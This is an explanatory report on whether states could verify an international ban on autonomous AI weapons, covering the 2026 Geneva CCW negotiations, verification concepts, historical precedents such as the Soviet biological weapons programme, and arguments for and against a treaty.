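# Verifying an international ban on AI weapons: what states would have to disclose about their intentions and their progress

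## What a ban on AI weapons would cover and what it means to verify one

A ban on AI weapons is a proposed international agreement under which states would give up, or accept limits on, weapons that use artificial intelligence to carry out part of an attack. Most of the diplomacy concerns autonomous weapons, which, once someone has activated them, identify, select and attack targets by themselves. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet. In November 2026 the CCW's member states agreed to spend another two years developing an "instrument", a diplomatic term for a text that may or may not be legally binding.

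A state that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have given it up too. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether its drones carry software that picks its own targets, because drones with and without that software may look alike even up close. To prove its good faith, a state might therefore have to disclose what it plans to build and how it plans to use it (its intentions), and how far its programmes have moved from research towards deployment (their development state). Much of the argument over a ban is about whether states could show these things and what disadvantages they would face if they did.

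### What people mean by an AI weapon

An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the news agency AFP, in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. AI expands what such a weapon can do. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that drones with AI can now select a target that nobody chose in advance and adapt to their surroundings. The Turkish outlet Anews explains in a guide to the Geneva talks that whoever launches such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

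Armies also use AI earlier in an attack, to sift intelligence and propose targets to people, and they already do so on a large scale. A person still approves the strike, so the weapon is not autonomous, and a state could fight this way while fully complying with a ban on autonomous weapons. The US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Many people presumably shared the work, so the rate gives only a rough idea of the tempo, but it shows why de Roucy-Rochegonde asks whether the human in such a system exercises judgement or is merely a rubber stamp. Rickli calls the Geneva agenda "very narrow" because it leaves out target generation.

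General-purpose AI models can also be used for attack, most obviously in cyberspace. A model that writes and checks code can find a flaw in a program, which helps both a programmer who wants to repair it and an intruder who wants to exploit it. Engineers and lawyers call this technology dual-use because it has civilian and military uses. Nothing in the model itself distinguishes the two, and there is no launcher or warhead to look for. Anyone who wanted to limit such models would probably monitor their developers or the compute, meaning processing power, needed to train and run them. The Geneva talks do not cover these models. They deal with autonomous weapons, as do most proposals for a ban.

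### Development, possession and use

A ban can cover using, possessing or developing a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids all three and has its own inspectors, while the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' protocol on incendiary weapons only restricts how states use them.

To check a ban on use, investigators need evidence from the battlefield, such as wreckage, video and the weapon's own records. This evidence comes after someone has broken the rule, and it may not show whether a person or a program chose the target, since a crater looks the same either way. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a particular attack.

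To verify a ban on possession, inspectors visit depots and bases and count weapons. This works well for missiles but badly for a feature that an armed force can install, remove or switch off. To verify a ban on development, inspectors would need evidence from laboratories, test ranges, budgets and source code. That evidence would give the earliest warning, but it is also what armed forces and their suppliers guard most closely.

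How hard a ban is to verify depends on how it defines the weapons. Paragraph 25 of the text that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operating the system. Capability is the important part of this description. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said for the record on the last day that the description depends on what a system can do and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript.

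A drone might have two modes. In one, the operator orders it to strike a particular column of vehicles. In the other, it patrols a valley and attacks whatever it classifies as a tank. In den Bosch distinguished attacks in which the planners have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, from those in which the system chooses among a whole class of objects. Only the patrol is autonomous in the sense of paragraph 25. But since the test is what a weapon can do, the drone would presumably count as an autonomous weapon even if its owner never used the second mode. Lawyers could work with that rule, but inspectors would find it awkward, because they would have to establish what the software could do and could not learn that by watching the drone in action.

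In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari raises a further difficulty. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs to work. The adopted wording is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. The combination that makes up "the weapon" is then not fixed and may not be known in advance. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it. His doubt matters for inspection because an inspector who has to count weapons needs to know where one ends and the next begins.

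### What it means to verify a ban

In arms control, verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its treaty obligations. It is separate from enforcement, which is what other states do after concluding that a party has cheated.

No verification system detects every breach, so negotiators have had to decide how much it must detect. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, gave the best-known answer in 1988, while the US Senate was considering the treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He considered verification effective if it would detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit of cheating. In 1992 James Baker, then Secretary of State, added that verification should also detect patterns of small violations that pose no immediate danger.

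Verification can miss minor breaches and still pass Nitze's test. Ten forbidden drones would hardly change the course of a war, but fifty thousand might. The test is strict, however, about how long detection and response take compared with breakout, which is a rapid move from apparent compliance to a usable forbidden capability.

Suppose a rival needs twelve months to build a significant force of banned missiles, and inspectors would notice after four. The treaty passes Nitze's test if the remaining eight months are enough time to respond. Suppose instead that the rival already owns fifty thousand drones, which are lawful because a human operator selects every target, and that a software update would let the drones select targets themselves. Breakout might then take days. Inspectors who discovered the update after a month would fail the test even if they never missed a case. Useful warning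 would have to come before the update, from signs of the state's progress, such as writing and testing the software, or of its intentions, such as planning to fight without operators.

Software engineers use "verification" to mean showing that a program meets its specification, by testing or mathematical proof. They normally have the code and work for people who want to know the answer, whereas a treaty verifier may face a government that wants to hide it. Even a perfect proof about a program doesn't show that the weapons in the field are running that program, or that they will still be running it next week. The Geneva drafts contain a good deal of the engineers' kind of verification, in the form of testing, evaluation and realistic simulation by the state that owns the weapon, but other states learn nothing from it unless the owner shares the results.

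Treaty verifiers have a fairly short list of tools:

- Declarations are a state's own statements about its weapons, facilities or policies, which others can compare with what they learn elsewhere.
- National technical means are the satellites, sensors and intelligence services with which a state watches others without their help.
- On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility or a weapon, often under "managed access" rules that let the host hide secrets unrelated to the treaty.
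- Data records are logs of what a weapon's sensors detected, what its software did and what people ordered.

States sometimes make declarations or host visits voluntarily, or under a political agreement, to reduce suspicion without proving compliance. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures.

### The Geneva text

The CCW has 128 parties, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). It decides by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal. None of its protocols has an inspectorate. The strictest on oversight, the 1996 protocol on mines, provides for annual reports and consultation between governments.

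From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met under the convention for 30 days of formal sessions to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". It worked from a draft that in den Bosch revised during the talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, shows how much checking states were then prepared to discuss. The draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the body of law that protects civilians and limits the means of warfare. It would also prohibit using autonomous weapons where their effects could not be anticipated and limited as that law requires. States were also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons incapable of lawful use,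 apart from the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures.

On compliance, the December draft had three provisions:

- States should conduct legal reviews, in which a government examines a weapon it is studying, developing or acquiring and decides whether international law would forbid its use.
- The draft encouraged states to exchange their practices in this area voluntarily, with an exception for national security and commercial secrets that suits defence ministries and manufacturers alike.
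- States must ensure effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that might involve violations, and to take appropriate action.

All three leave a state to check its own compliance. The draft had no inspections, no duty to declare weapons or programmes to other states, and no international body to receive complaints. It therefore offered almost no verification as defined above, which requires others to judge a party's compliance. The exchange of practices came closest, but participation was voluntary.

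### What went in the last week

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the morning of 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft and explained the changes, as recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations could not accept "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already had. The chair therefore dropped the paragraph and suggested that it might return in later negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Ireland and New Zealand were among those who regretted the loss, and Germany said for the record that it still considered these issues an integral part of any future instrument.

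This was probably the most important deletion of the week for verification. A rule about stockpiles gives inspectors something to inspect, at least in principle. Without it, the elements deal mainly with how states use autonomous weapons, and evidence of use comes latest.

The chair, In den Bosch, had also shortened the provision on incidents. He said paragraph 46 now kept only "the essence that is needed", without interfering in internal matters. The words about investigating and reporting were gone, and the British delegate pointed out that afternoon that the sentence no longer specified what the mechanisms were for. The United States wanted "need to" instead of "must" because it saw no existing legal duty, and Russia preferred "are encouraged to". The United Nations transcript shows delegates going through the text paragraph by paragraph all afternoon, and nobody proposes any international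 check.

Delegates argued at more length over paragraph 39C, which held that autonomous weapons should be adequately reliable, predictable and traceable. An earlier version also included "explainable", but that word was gone by 3 September. Traceability is the property relevant to a treaty, because it would preserve the data that an investigator would ask for after a suspicious attack. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining it as recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Pakistan could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without it. Israel objected that the standard and its connection with humanitarian law were unclear, and supported an American proposal to delete the whole subparagraph. Türkiye said that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns, and asked for a qualifier.

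States also disagreed over paragraph 47, which would have them take the prohibitions and other measures into account when designing and developing weapons. Russia called it redundant and asked the chair to replace it with a passage on considering risks from the group's 2019 report, which covers risks such as losing control of a system during design, development, testing and deployment. Brazil answered that the design phase is the most critical for later compliance and that the requirement appeared nowhere else in the text. Pakistan said that if the paragraph was redundant, keeping it would do little harm.

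The final bargaining took place behind closed doors. In den Bosch stopped the clock on the evening of 4 September, the formal date of adoption, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the adopted text had lost by then:

- the references to design and development
- the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
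- the mention of ethical considerations
- the wider reference to international law as a whole, which had shrunk to international humanitarian law

The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. IANS, again relaying the Washington Post, reports that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day and also removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, and the Post relied partly on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. But the public record of 3 September is consistent with their accounts. In open session, the American delegate had already asked to delete the traceability provision, and the Russian delegate had asked to delete the one on design.

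### What the adopted report provides on checking

The group's adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, leaves checking to each state, mainly through the legal review in paragraph 37. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to review new weapons, but not to publish the results. States outside the protocol, including Türkiye and the United States, have no such treaty duty, and both had objected to the wording in the draft. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that each state conducts these reviews according to its own obligations. It also said that the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day. No delegation contradicted this in the open meeting.

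A government's legal review may still stop or change a bad weapon before soldiers receive it. But the review is weak evidence of compliance for outsiders, because the state under suspicion writes it about its own weapon and may keep it secret.

In den Bosch presented the report the following week to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes the session. The chair's summary of the agreed elements covered the characterisation of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, including its prohibitions, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability. It did not mention international verification. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Even so, the group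 had never before agreed on so much, and Human Rights Watch, despite its criticism, judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### The votes of autumn 2026

Support for negotiations is broad. By September, 76 states had backed them, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, according to Human Rights Watch. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally-binding restrictions on ’killer robots’* gives the count as 163 in favour and five against, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Such resolutions are not binding, and a majority has little effect in the CCW because it works by consensus.

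The Review Conference, which the CCW holds every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had set out campaigners' request for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, but the conference did not grant it. The United States and Russia, which sees no convincing case for new restrictions, opposed a binding agreement, and some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that it had settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the word "elaborate" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

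The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. In 2028 the group is to recommend what legal form the result should take. The mandate also covers "other possible measures", according to a summary by Anews. These could include inspections, declarations or shared records, provided that none of the 128 parties objects.

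## The case that a formal ban would be ineffective

Sceptics expect a binding protocol to change little, even if the Geneva talks produce one in 2028 and the major military powers sign it. They argue that a state could easily hide the banned feature and would gain a great deal from it in wartime. A state that gave it up while its rival cheated would then be worse off than if neither had signed.

### A forbidden feature made of software

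An attack drone carries a camera, a flight computer, motors, an explosive charge and a radio. In the simplest case, a pilot watches the video and steers the drone into the target. Many drones are more automated. Some navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images. Others keep following a vehicle once the pilot has marked it, so the pilot does not have to steer for the last few seconds. Neither function makes a weapon autonomous in the sense used in Geneva, because a person still picks the target.

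To pick its own target, the drone needs a program that recognises likely targets in the video and a rule for what to do when it finds one. A lawful version marks a tank on the screen and waits for the pilot to confirm the attack, while a forbidden version attacks without confirmation. Both can use the same camera, processor and recognition program, and they may differ only in a single setting. An inspector who took the drone apart would find nothing unusual, and would learn from the code only how the drone was set that day.

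Armies have good reasons to keep the permitted functions. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September 2026 that it understood that the agreed elements do not rule out autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. A treaty that allowed these functions would leave most of the components of an autonomous weapon in lawful service.

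A ban based on capability, like the Geneva description, might cover any drone that could select targets after a change of settings, and armies would be very unlikely to scrap them all. A ban on using the autonomous mode would let armies keep the drones, but then nobody could tell before a war which mode they would use. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a Washington think tank's study of past attempts at arms control, finds that agreements work better when they draw a simple line, such as "no gas". A rule about one setting in an otherwise lawful weapon is much less simple.

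The argument applies to some weapons more than others. A software update cannot make a cheap drone autonomous if the drone lacks a suitable processor. A drone whose recognition program has not been tested on camouflaged vehicles in bad weather may attack the wrong targets, or none. Developers have to collect images, train the program and test it, which takes time and may leave traces. Engineers have also proposed technical ways to show that a person was in control. The sceptics' argument is strongest for an army that already has thousands of capable drones and has finished its testing.

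### What autonomy is worth in a war

The radio link is the weak point of a remotely controlled weapon. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the pilot and the drone use, until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. The link tends to fail close to the target, where the enemy puts its jammers and the drone flies so low that hills and buildings also block the radio. If the pilot has already marked a vehicle by then, the drone may be able to finish the attack. If not, a piloted drone is useless, while an autonomous one can go on searching.

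Another way around jamming is to control a drone through a thin optical fibre that unspools behind it, as both sides in Ukraine do. Radio noise doesn't affect the signal in the fibre, but the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Autonomy also saves labour, since one person can launch many weapons without steering each one. The military gain from autonomy is therefore probably large, though it depends on what the enemy does and what alternatives an army has.

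The sacrifice a ban requires also varies over time. In peacetime, a state gives up little by keeping its pilots in control. In a long war against an enemy with good jammers, it might lose most of its drones by following the rule. CNAS describes early 20th-century attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. States held back at first when war came, but abandoned the limits once they proved impractical. The rules required a submarine to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking the ship, which meant surfacing within range of any guns on board. Requiring a drone to keep a radio link open would expose it in a similar way.

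CNAS also summarises the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who each compared weapons that states restricted with weapons that they did not. Both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor, since states are more reluctant to give up a weapon that is useful and has few substitutes. The number of states that can build it also matters. A few governments can agree limits on long-range missiles among themselves, but many can acquire autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that some are easy to buy or even make, including for criminal groups. She meant this as a reason to regulate them quickly, but it also means that a treaty would have to bind many parties.

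### The danger of complying alone

Two rival states might both prefer having no autonomous weapons on either side to having them on both. But the worst outcome for each would be to lack them while the other has them. A state with no plan to attack may therefore cheat just because it suspects its rival is cheating.

American officials and advisers have worried for years that a ban would be ineffective. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, opposed a ban in 2021 and wanted more military investment in AI instead. Gizmodo's *U.S. Opposes Autonomous Weapons Ban, Cites 'What About China' Argument* (2021) reported that the commission feared authoritarian states would field AI weapons without the testing and ethical rules that bind the US military.

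An invented example shows how good detection would have to be. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, C what it loses if others catch it, and p the chance that they catch it in time to deny it the gain. Honest compliance counts as zero. On average, cheating then brings

(1 − p) × G − p × C.

A state can expect to gain by cheating unless p, the chance of being caught, exceeds G/(G + C), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and C is the penalty if caught. If G and C are both 10, the threshold is 0.5, so the other states need a better than even chance of catching the cheat. If G is instead 30, perhaps because the weapon keeps working under jamming, the threshold rises to 0.75. A harsh enough penalty can make up for poor detection, but if p were only 0.1, C would have to be more than nine times G, or more than 270 for a gain of 30.

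The example assumes that a state caught in time loses the whole gain. That may be too optimistic for software, because a state can delete a program in front of inspectors and keep a copy. If it keeps half the gain after being caught, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 when G is 10. When G is 30, the state gains by cheating even if the others are certain to notice, because it keeps 15 and loses 10.

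The example also leaves out factors that favour a treaty. A state that cheats may provoke its rival into leaving the agreement, and losing the rival's restraint could hurt more than any sanction. The example covers a single decision, whereas governments deal with each other for decades and may value a reputation for keeping their word. Leaders also don't know the true value of p, and a cautious government might comply even when the odds favour cheating. Nobody can measure G or C for a real state, so the example can't show whether a ban would fail, but it does show why sceptics focus so much on detection when the weapon is valuable.

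### The secret Soviet programme

Sceptics' main historical example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The treaty has no inspectors, and an attempt to add a verification protocol failed in 2001. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

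The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Within about two years, it was expanding the work it had promised to give up. To hide much of this work, the government created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology enterprise. At its height in the 1980s, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites, working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. It built a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

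In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident and raised the matter with Moscow in 1980, but it could not prove its case. Some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and told American officials much more. That year, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed.

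A weapons programme with the workforce of a large industry thus stayed mostly hidden for about 16 years, and outsiders learned its extent from a man who had helped run it. The Soviet Union also faced few consequences for its violation. Britain and the United States wanted good relations with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, so they pressed him in private, and nobody took the matter to the Security Council. In the invented example, this corresponds to low values of both p and C.

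Honest compliance did not reassure the other side either. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the United States ended its offensive programme, but Alibek later wrote that he and his Soviet colleagues had assumed the Americans were still secretly working on them. Neither side had a way to check its assumptions about the other.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence that inspection would have been useless. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts hid equipment and denied everything, but the visitors knew from Pasechnik what to look for and left convinced that the Soviet Union had been developing weapons. But Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to such visits, and the exchange of visits broke down in the 1990s.

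### How far germs resemble software

A verifier faces some of the same problems in software as in biology. A laboratory that makes vaccines has equipment and staff that could also make weapons, and a company that teaches cars to recognise pedestrians has skills that an arms maker could use. In both fields, a small amount of material can be decisive, and the purpose of the work matters more than its appearance.

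In some respects, software is easier to hide than biological weapons. To make anthrax in quantity, a state needs fermentation tanks, high-containment buildings and a place to test, and an accident can kill people nearby. A program can be copied in seconds with no risk of such an accident. A few hundred engineers might be enough to write one, and the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program secret with a workforce many times larger. Banned software is also easier to disguise. Hardly any country openly keeps biological weapons, so the discovery of a stockpile would be damning, whereas armies openly keep drones that differ from the forbidden kind only in their settings.

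The comparison gives the sceptics less support once a weapon is used in war. The Soviet Union never used its modern biological weapons in a war, so its enemies had no wreckage to examine. Armies want autonomous drones for everyday fighting and would lose thousands of them over enemy territory, where engineers could recover the memory chips. Many soldiers would also know how the weapons worked. A state could probably keep autonomous software secret until a war began, but it would struggle to use it for months without being found out.

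The Soviet case is therefore a good guide to the years before a war, when a treaty is supposed to provide warning, but a poorer guide to what happens once the weapons are in use. Sceptics would reply that proof of cheating in the third month of a war comes too late, and they would be right if the treaty is judged on whether it gives timely warning.

### Scholars who doubt arms control in general

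Some scholars would expect a ban to fail even if drones were as easy to count as battleships. The political scientist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that arms control between hostile states must fail. He reasoned that states arm because they have political quarrels, and that they will not accept limits on the weapons that matter to them until those quarrels end. By then they can easily agree to limits, but the treaty is less important because they have less need of the weapons.

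Michaela Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) applies this thinking to a century of American practice. The study, published in August by the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, argues that the United States keeps its agreements to the letter and even avoids programmes that might go against their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. Dodge also argues that American officials wrongly assume their opponents think as they do. One example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. Many Americans expected that the Soviet Union, with fewer defences to overcome, would have less reason to build more missiles and warheads, but it built many more warheads anyway. In 2002, the year the United States left the treaty, Russia signed an agreement to reduce its strategic forces.

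The American forecast was wrong, but much of the Soviet build-up did not involve cheating. The agreement on offensive weapons that accompanied the 1972 treaty capped missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries took advantage of this by putting several warheads on each missile. A better-drafted agreement might have prevented this.

Keith Payne, a co-founder of the institute, writes in the foreword that Washington tends to put the survival of an agreement first, and so is reluctant to accuse violators or act against them. This point matters more for AI weapons. If Payne is right, even excellent monitoring would not be enough. A rival that expects no punishment has a C close to zero, so the threshold for p in the invented example approaches 1.

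Gray's argument is hard to test, because any successful treaty can count as proof that relations had already improved. CNAS, however, points out that Washington and Moscow concluded several successful agreements despite their mutual hostility. The two sides disagree about whether states can share an interest in limiting a weapon while they remain enemies. Even Dodge doesn't recommend that the United States stop negotiating. The study proposes a "Red Team" of officials who would challenge the optimistic assumptions of their own negotiators.

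### What the objecting governments say

Governments that resist a binding treaty mostly give reasons other than the difficulty of verifying it. The objection that nobody could verify a ban is about evidence, so better inspection methods might answer it. But a government may oppose any ban because it thinks the weapons are useful or the rules unnecessary, and even perfect inspection would not change its mind.

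Russia's stated position is largely of the second kind. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 meeting that prepared the CCW's Review Conference, Russia's delegate said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm under that law, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. A separate United Nations transcript records Russia complaining a day earlier that some countries and campaigners justify new prohibitions with humanitarian concerns that are "very often invented". None of these statements mentions cheating or the difficulty of inspection.

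The United States gives a more detailed set of reasons. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), find three arguments that recur in its statements to the expert group:

- Existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, for instance in telling soldiers from civilians.
- A fixed standard of human control could put US forces at a disadvantage against enemies who do not follow one.
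- Commanders, operators and those who approve a weapon remain responsible for what it does.

American policy calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgement, which vary with the weapon and the situation. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input than one that hunts for targets in a city. In March 2026, the US delegation therefore refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations found this too weak to protect civilians, according to a campaign group's account of the session (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Mako and Al-Thani also have doubts about the American approach. They point to reports from Gaza that Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target an AI system proposed, and warn that a flexible standard can turn into a formality when targets come too fast.

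Only the second American argument is close to the sceptics' case, and even it is ambiguous. An enemy may be unconstrained because it never signed a treaty or because it signed one and cheated. Verification would help only against an enemy that signed and cheated.

The United States also objects to international control as such. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on AI in the military domain, after supporting a similar one the year before. It called attempts to settle the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" that would stifle innovation, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. At the Review Conference in November 2026, it proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. In September, however, its delegate suggested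 that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, as a confidence-building measure. Other states would learn something about a state's procedures from such exchanges, but not whether it followed them.

On the last day of the expert group's session, Türkiye's delegate went further than either in one respect, saying that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Türkiye also wanted to protect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, and would not accept a duty to share source code or training data. If enough states object to inspection in this way, a ban will be unverifiable partly because they have refused the means of verifying it.

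India, too, wants any framework to leave room for legitimate research, and told the September meeting that states live in "different security realities". Governments may also have reasons they do not state publicly. One that expects its rivals to cheat might prefer to talk about existing law, since accusing others of bad faith is undiplomatic and admitting a fear of falling behind is awkward. But concern about verification is a weak reason to prefer existing law, because outsiders would need much the same records and wreckage to check whether an autonomous weapon had complied with it as they would under a new treaty.

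Singapore does not oppose a binding treaty in principle, but its delegate said at the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be considered effective if the states with significant capabilities in autonomous weapons stayed out. Crootof makes the same point about weapons bans in general. Better verification might persuade a state to join if it fears that others would cheat, but it would do little to attract a state that wants to keep the weapon.

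## The case that a ban restrains states even without inspectors

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and a large group of governments support a protocol. They focus on the many people who would have to build, buy and use a forbidden weapon, whereas sceptics treat a state as a single actor that cheats whenever the odds are good. Most of the laws of war already work without inspectors. Nobody visits air bases to check that pilots will spare hospitals, yet the rule against attacking hospitals affects how air forces train pilots and choose targets. A government that waits for perfect verification before accepting a rule on autonomous weapons will probably never accept one.

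Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations before the November 2026 conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and urges them to go ahead without the others if necessary.

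### How a rule could work from the inside

When a state accepts a weapons ban, its defence ministry normally takes the weapon out of manuals and training courses and stops ordering it. After some years the army has no stock and few soldiers who know how to use the weapon. A commander who wanted it in an emergency would have to find a supplier and retrain the troops. Many bans also require states to make violations a crime, which gives an officer or engineer legal grounds to refuse an order to break the ban.

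Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that clear prohibitions create a stigma, which can influence armed groups and states outside the treaty. This stigma may also affect suppliers. The United States never joined the convention on cluster munitions, but in 2016 Textron, the last American company making them, announced it would stop. The company said orders had fallen and the political climate made export approvals hard to get.

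These pressures depend on people being free to object, and they did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. National law is also patchy. The treaty against anti-personnel mines requires its members to punish violations, but more than 50 of them have not passed adequate laws, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*.

If a ban restrains states mainly through stigma, a formal treaty may not be the only way to create that stigma. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute criticises the "ban or bust" tone of the debate in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. He reports that some policymakers see political declarations and guidance on existing law as useful steps, while others fear that modest steps would close off stronger ones. A declaration might change what armies consider acceptable,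 but it would not oblige any parliament to pass a criminal law.

### Bullets, fragments and lasers

In 1899, states meeting at The Hague agreed that in wars with one another they would not use bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. British forces had used such bullets in colonial campaigns, arguing that ordinary ones did not stop a charging man. The declaration set up no organization to check compliance, but for more than a century armies have mostly issued rifle bullets with a full metal jacket, which are not designed to expand. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes using expanding bullets a war crime.

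Armies gave up fairly little by renouncing expanding bullets. Jacketed bullets feed reliably in automatic rifles and penetrate cover better, and at high speed they can tumble and cause terrible wounds. Police forces often prefer expanding bullets, which are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. The United States never joined the declaration and does not consider these bullets unlawful in themselves. In the past decade it has bought some for army pistols.

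In 1980, states adopted the CCW's first protocol, which prohibits any weapon whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, such as glass or plastic. The protocol has no compliance mechanism, and nobody has documented a serious violation. But metal fragments serve the same purpose, so armies had no reason to want the banned weapon, and this record is almost no evidence that a ban can restrain armies that want a weapon.

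Campaigners emphasize the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers more, because states agreed on it before the weapons had spread. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, but does not forbid developing or owning them. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, presents it as proof that early regulation works. Blinding lasers were a real prospect in 1995, when the US military cancelled a rifle-mounted laser weapon and a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for export. No army appears to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

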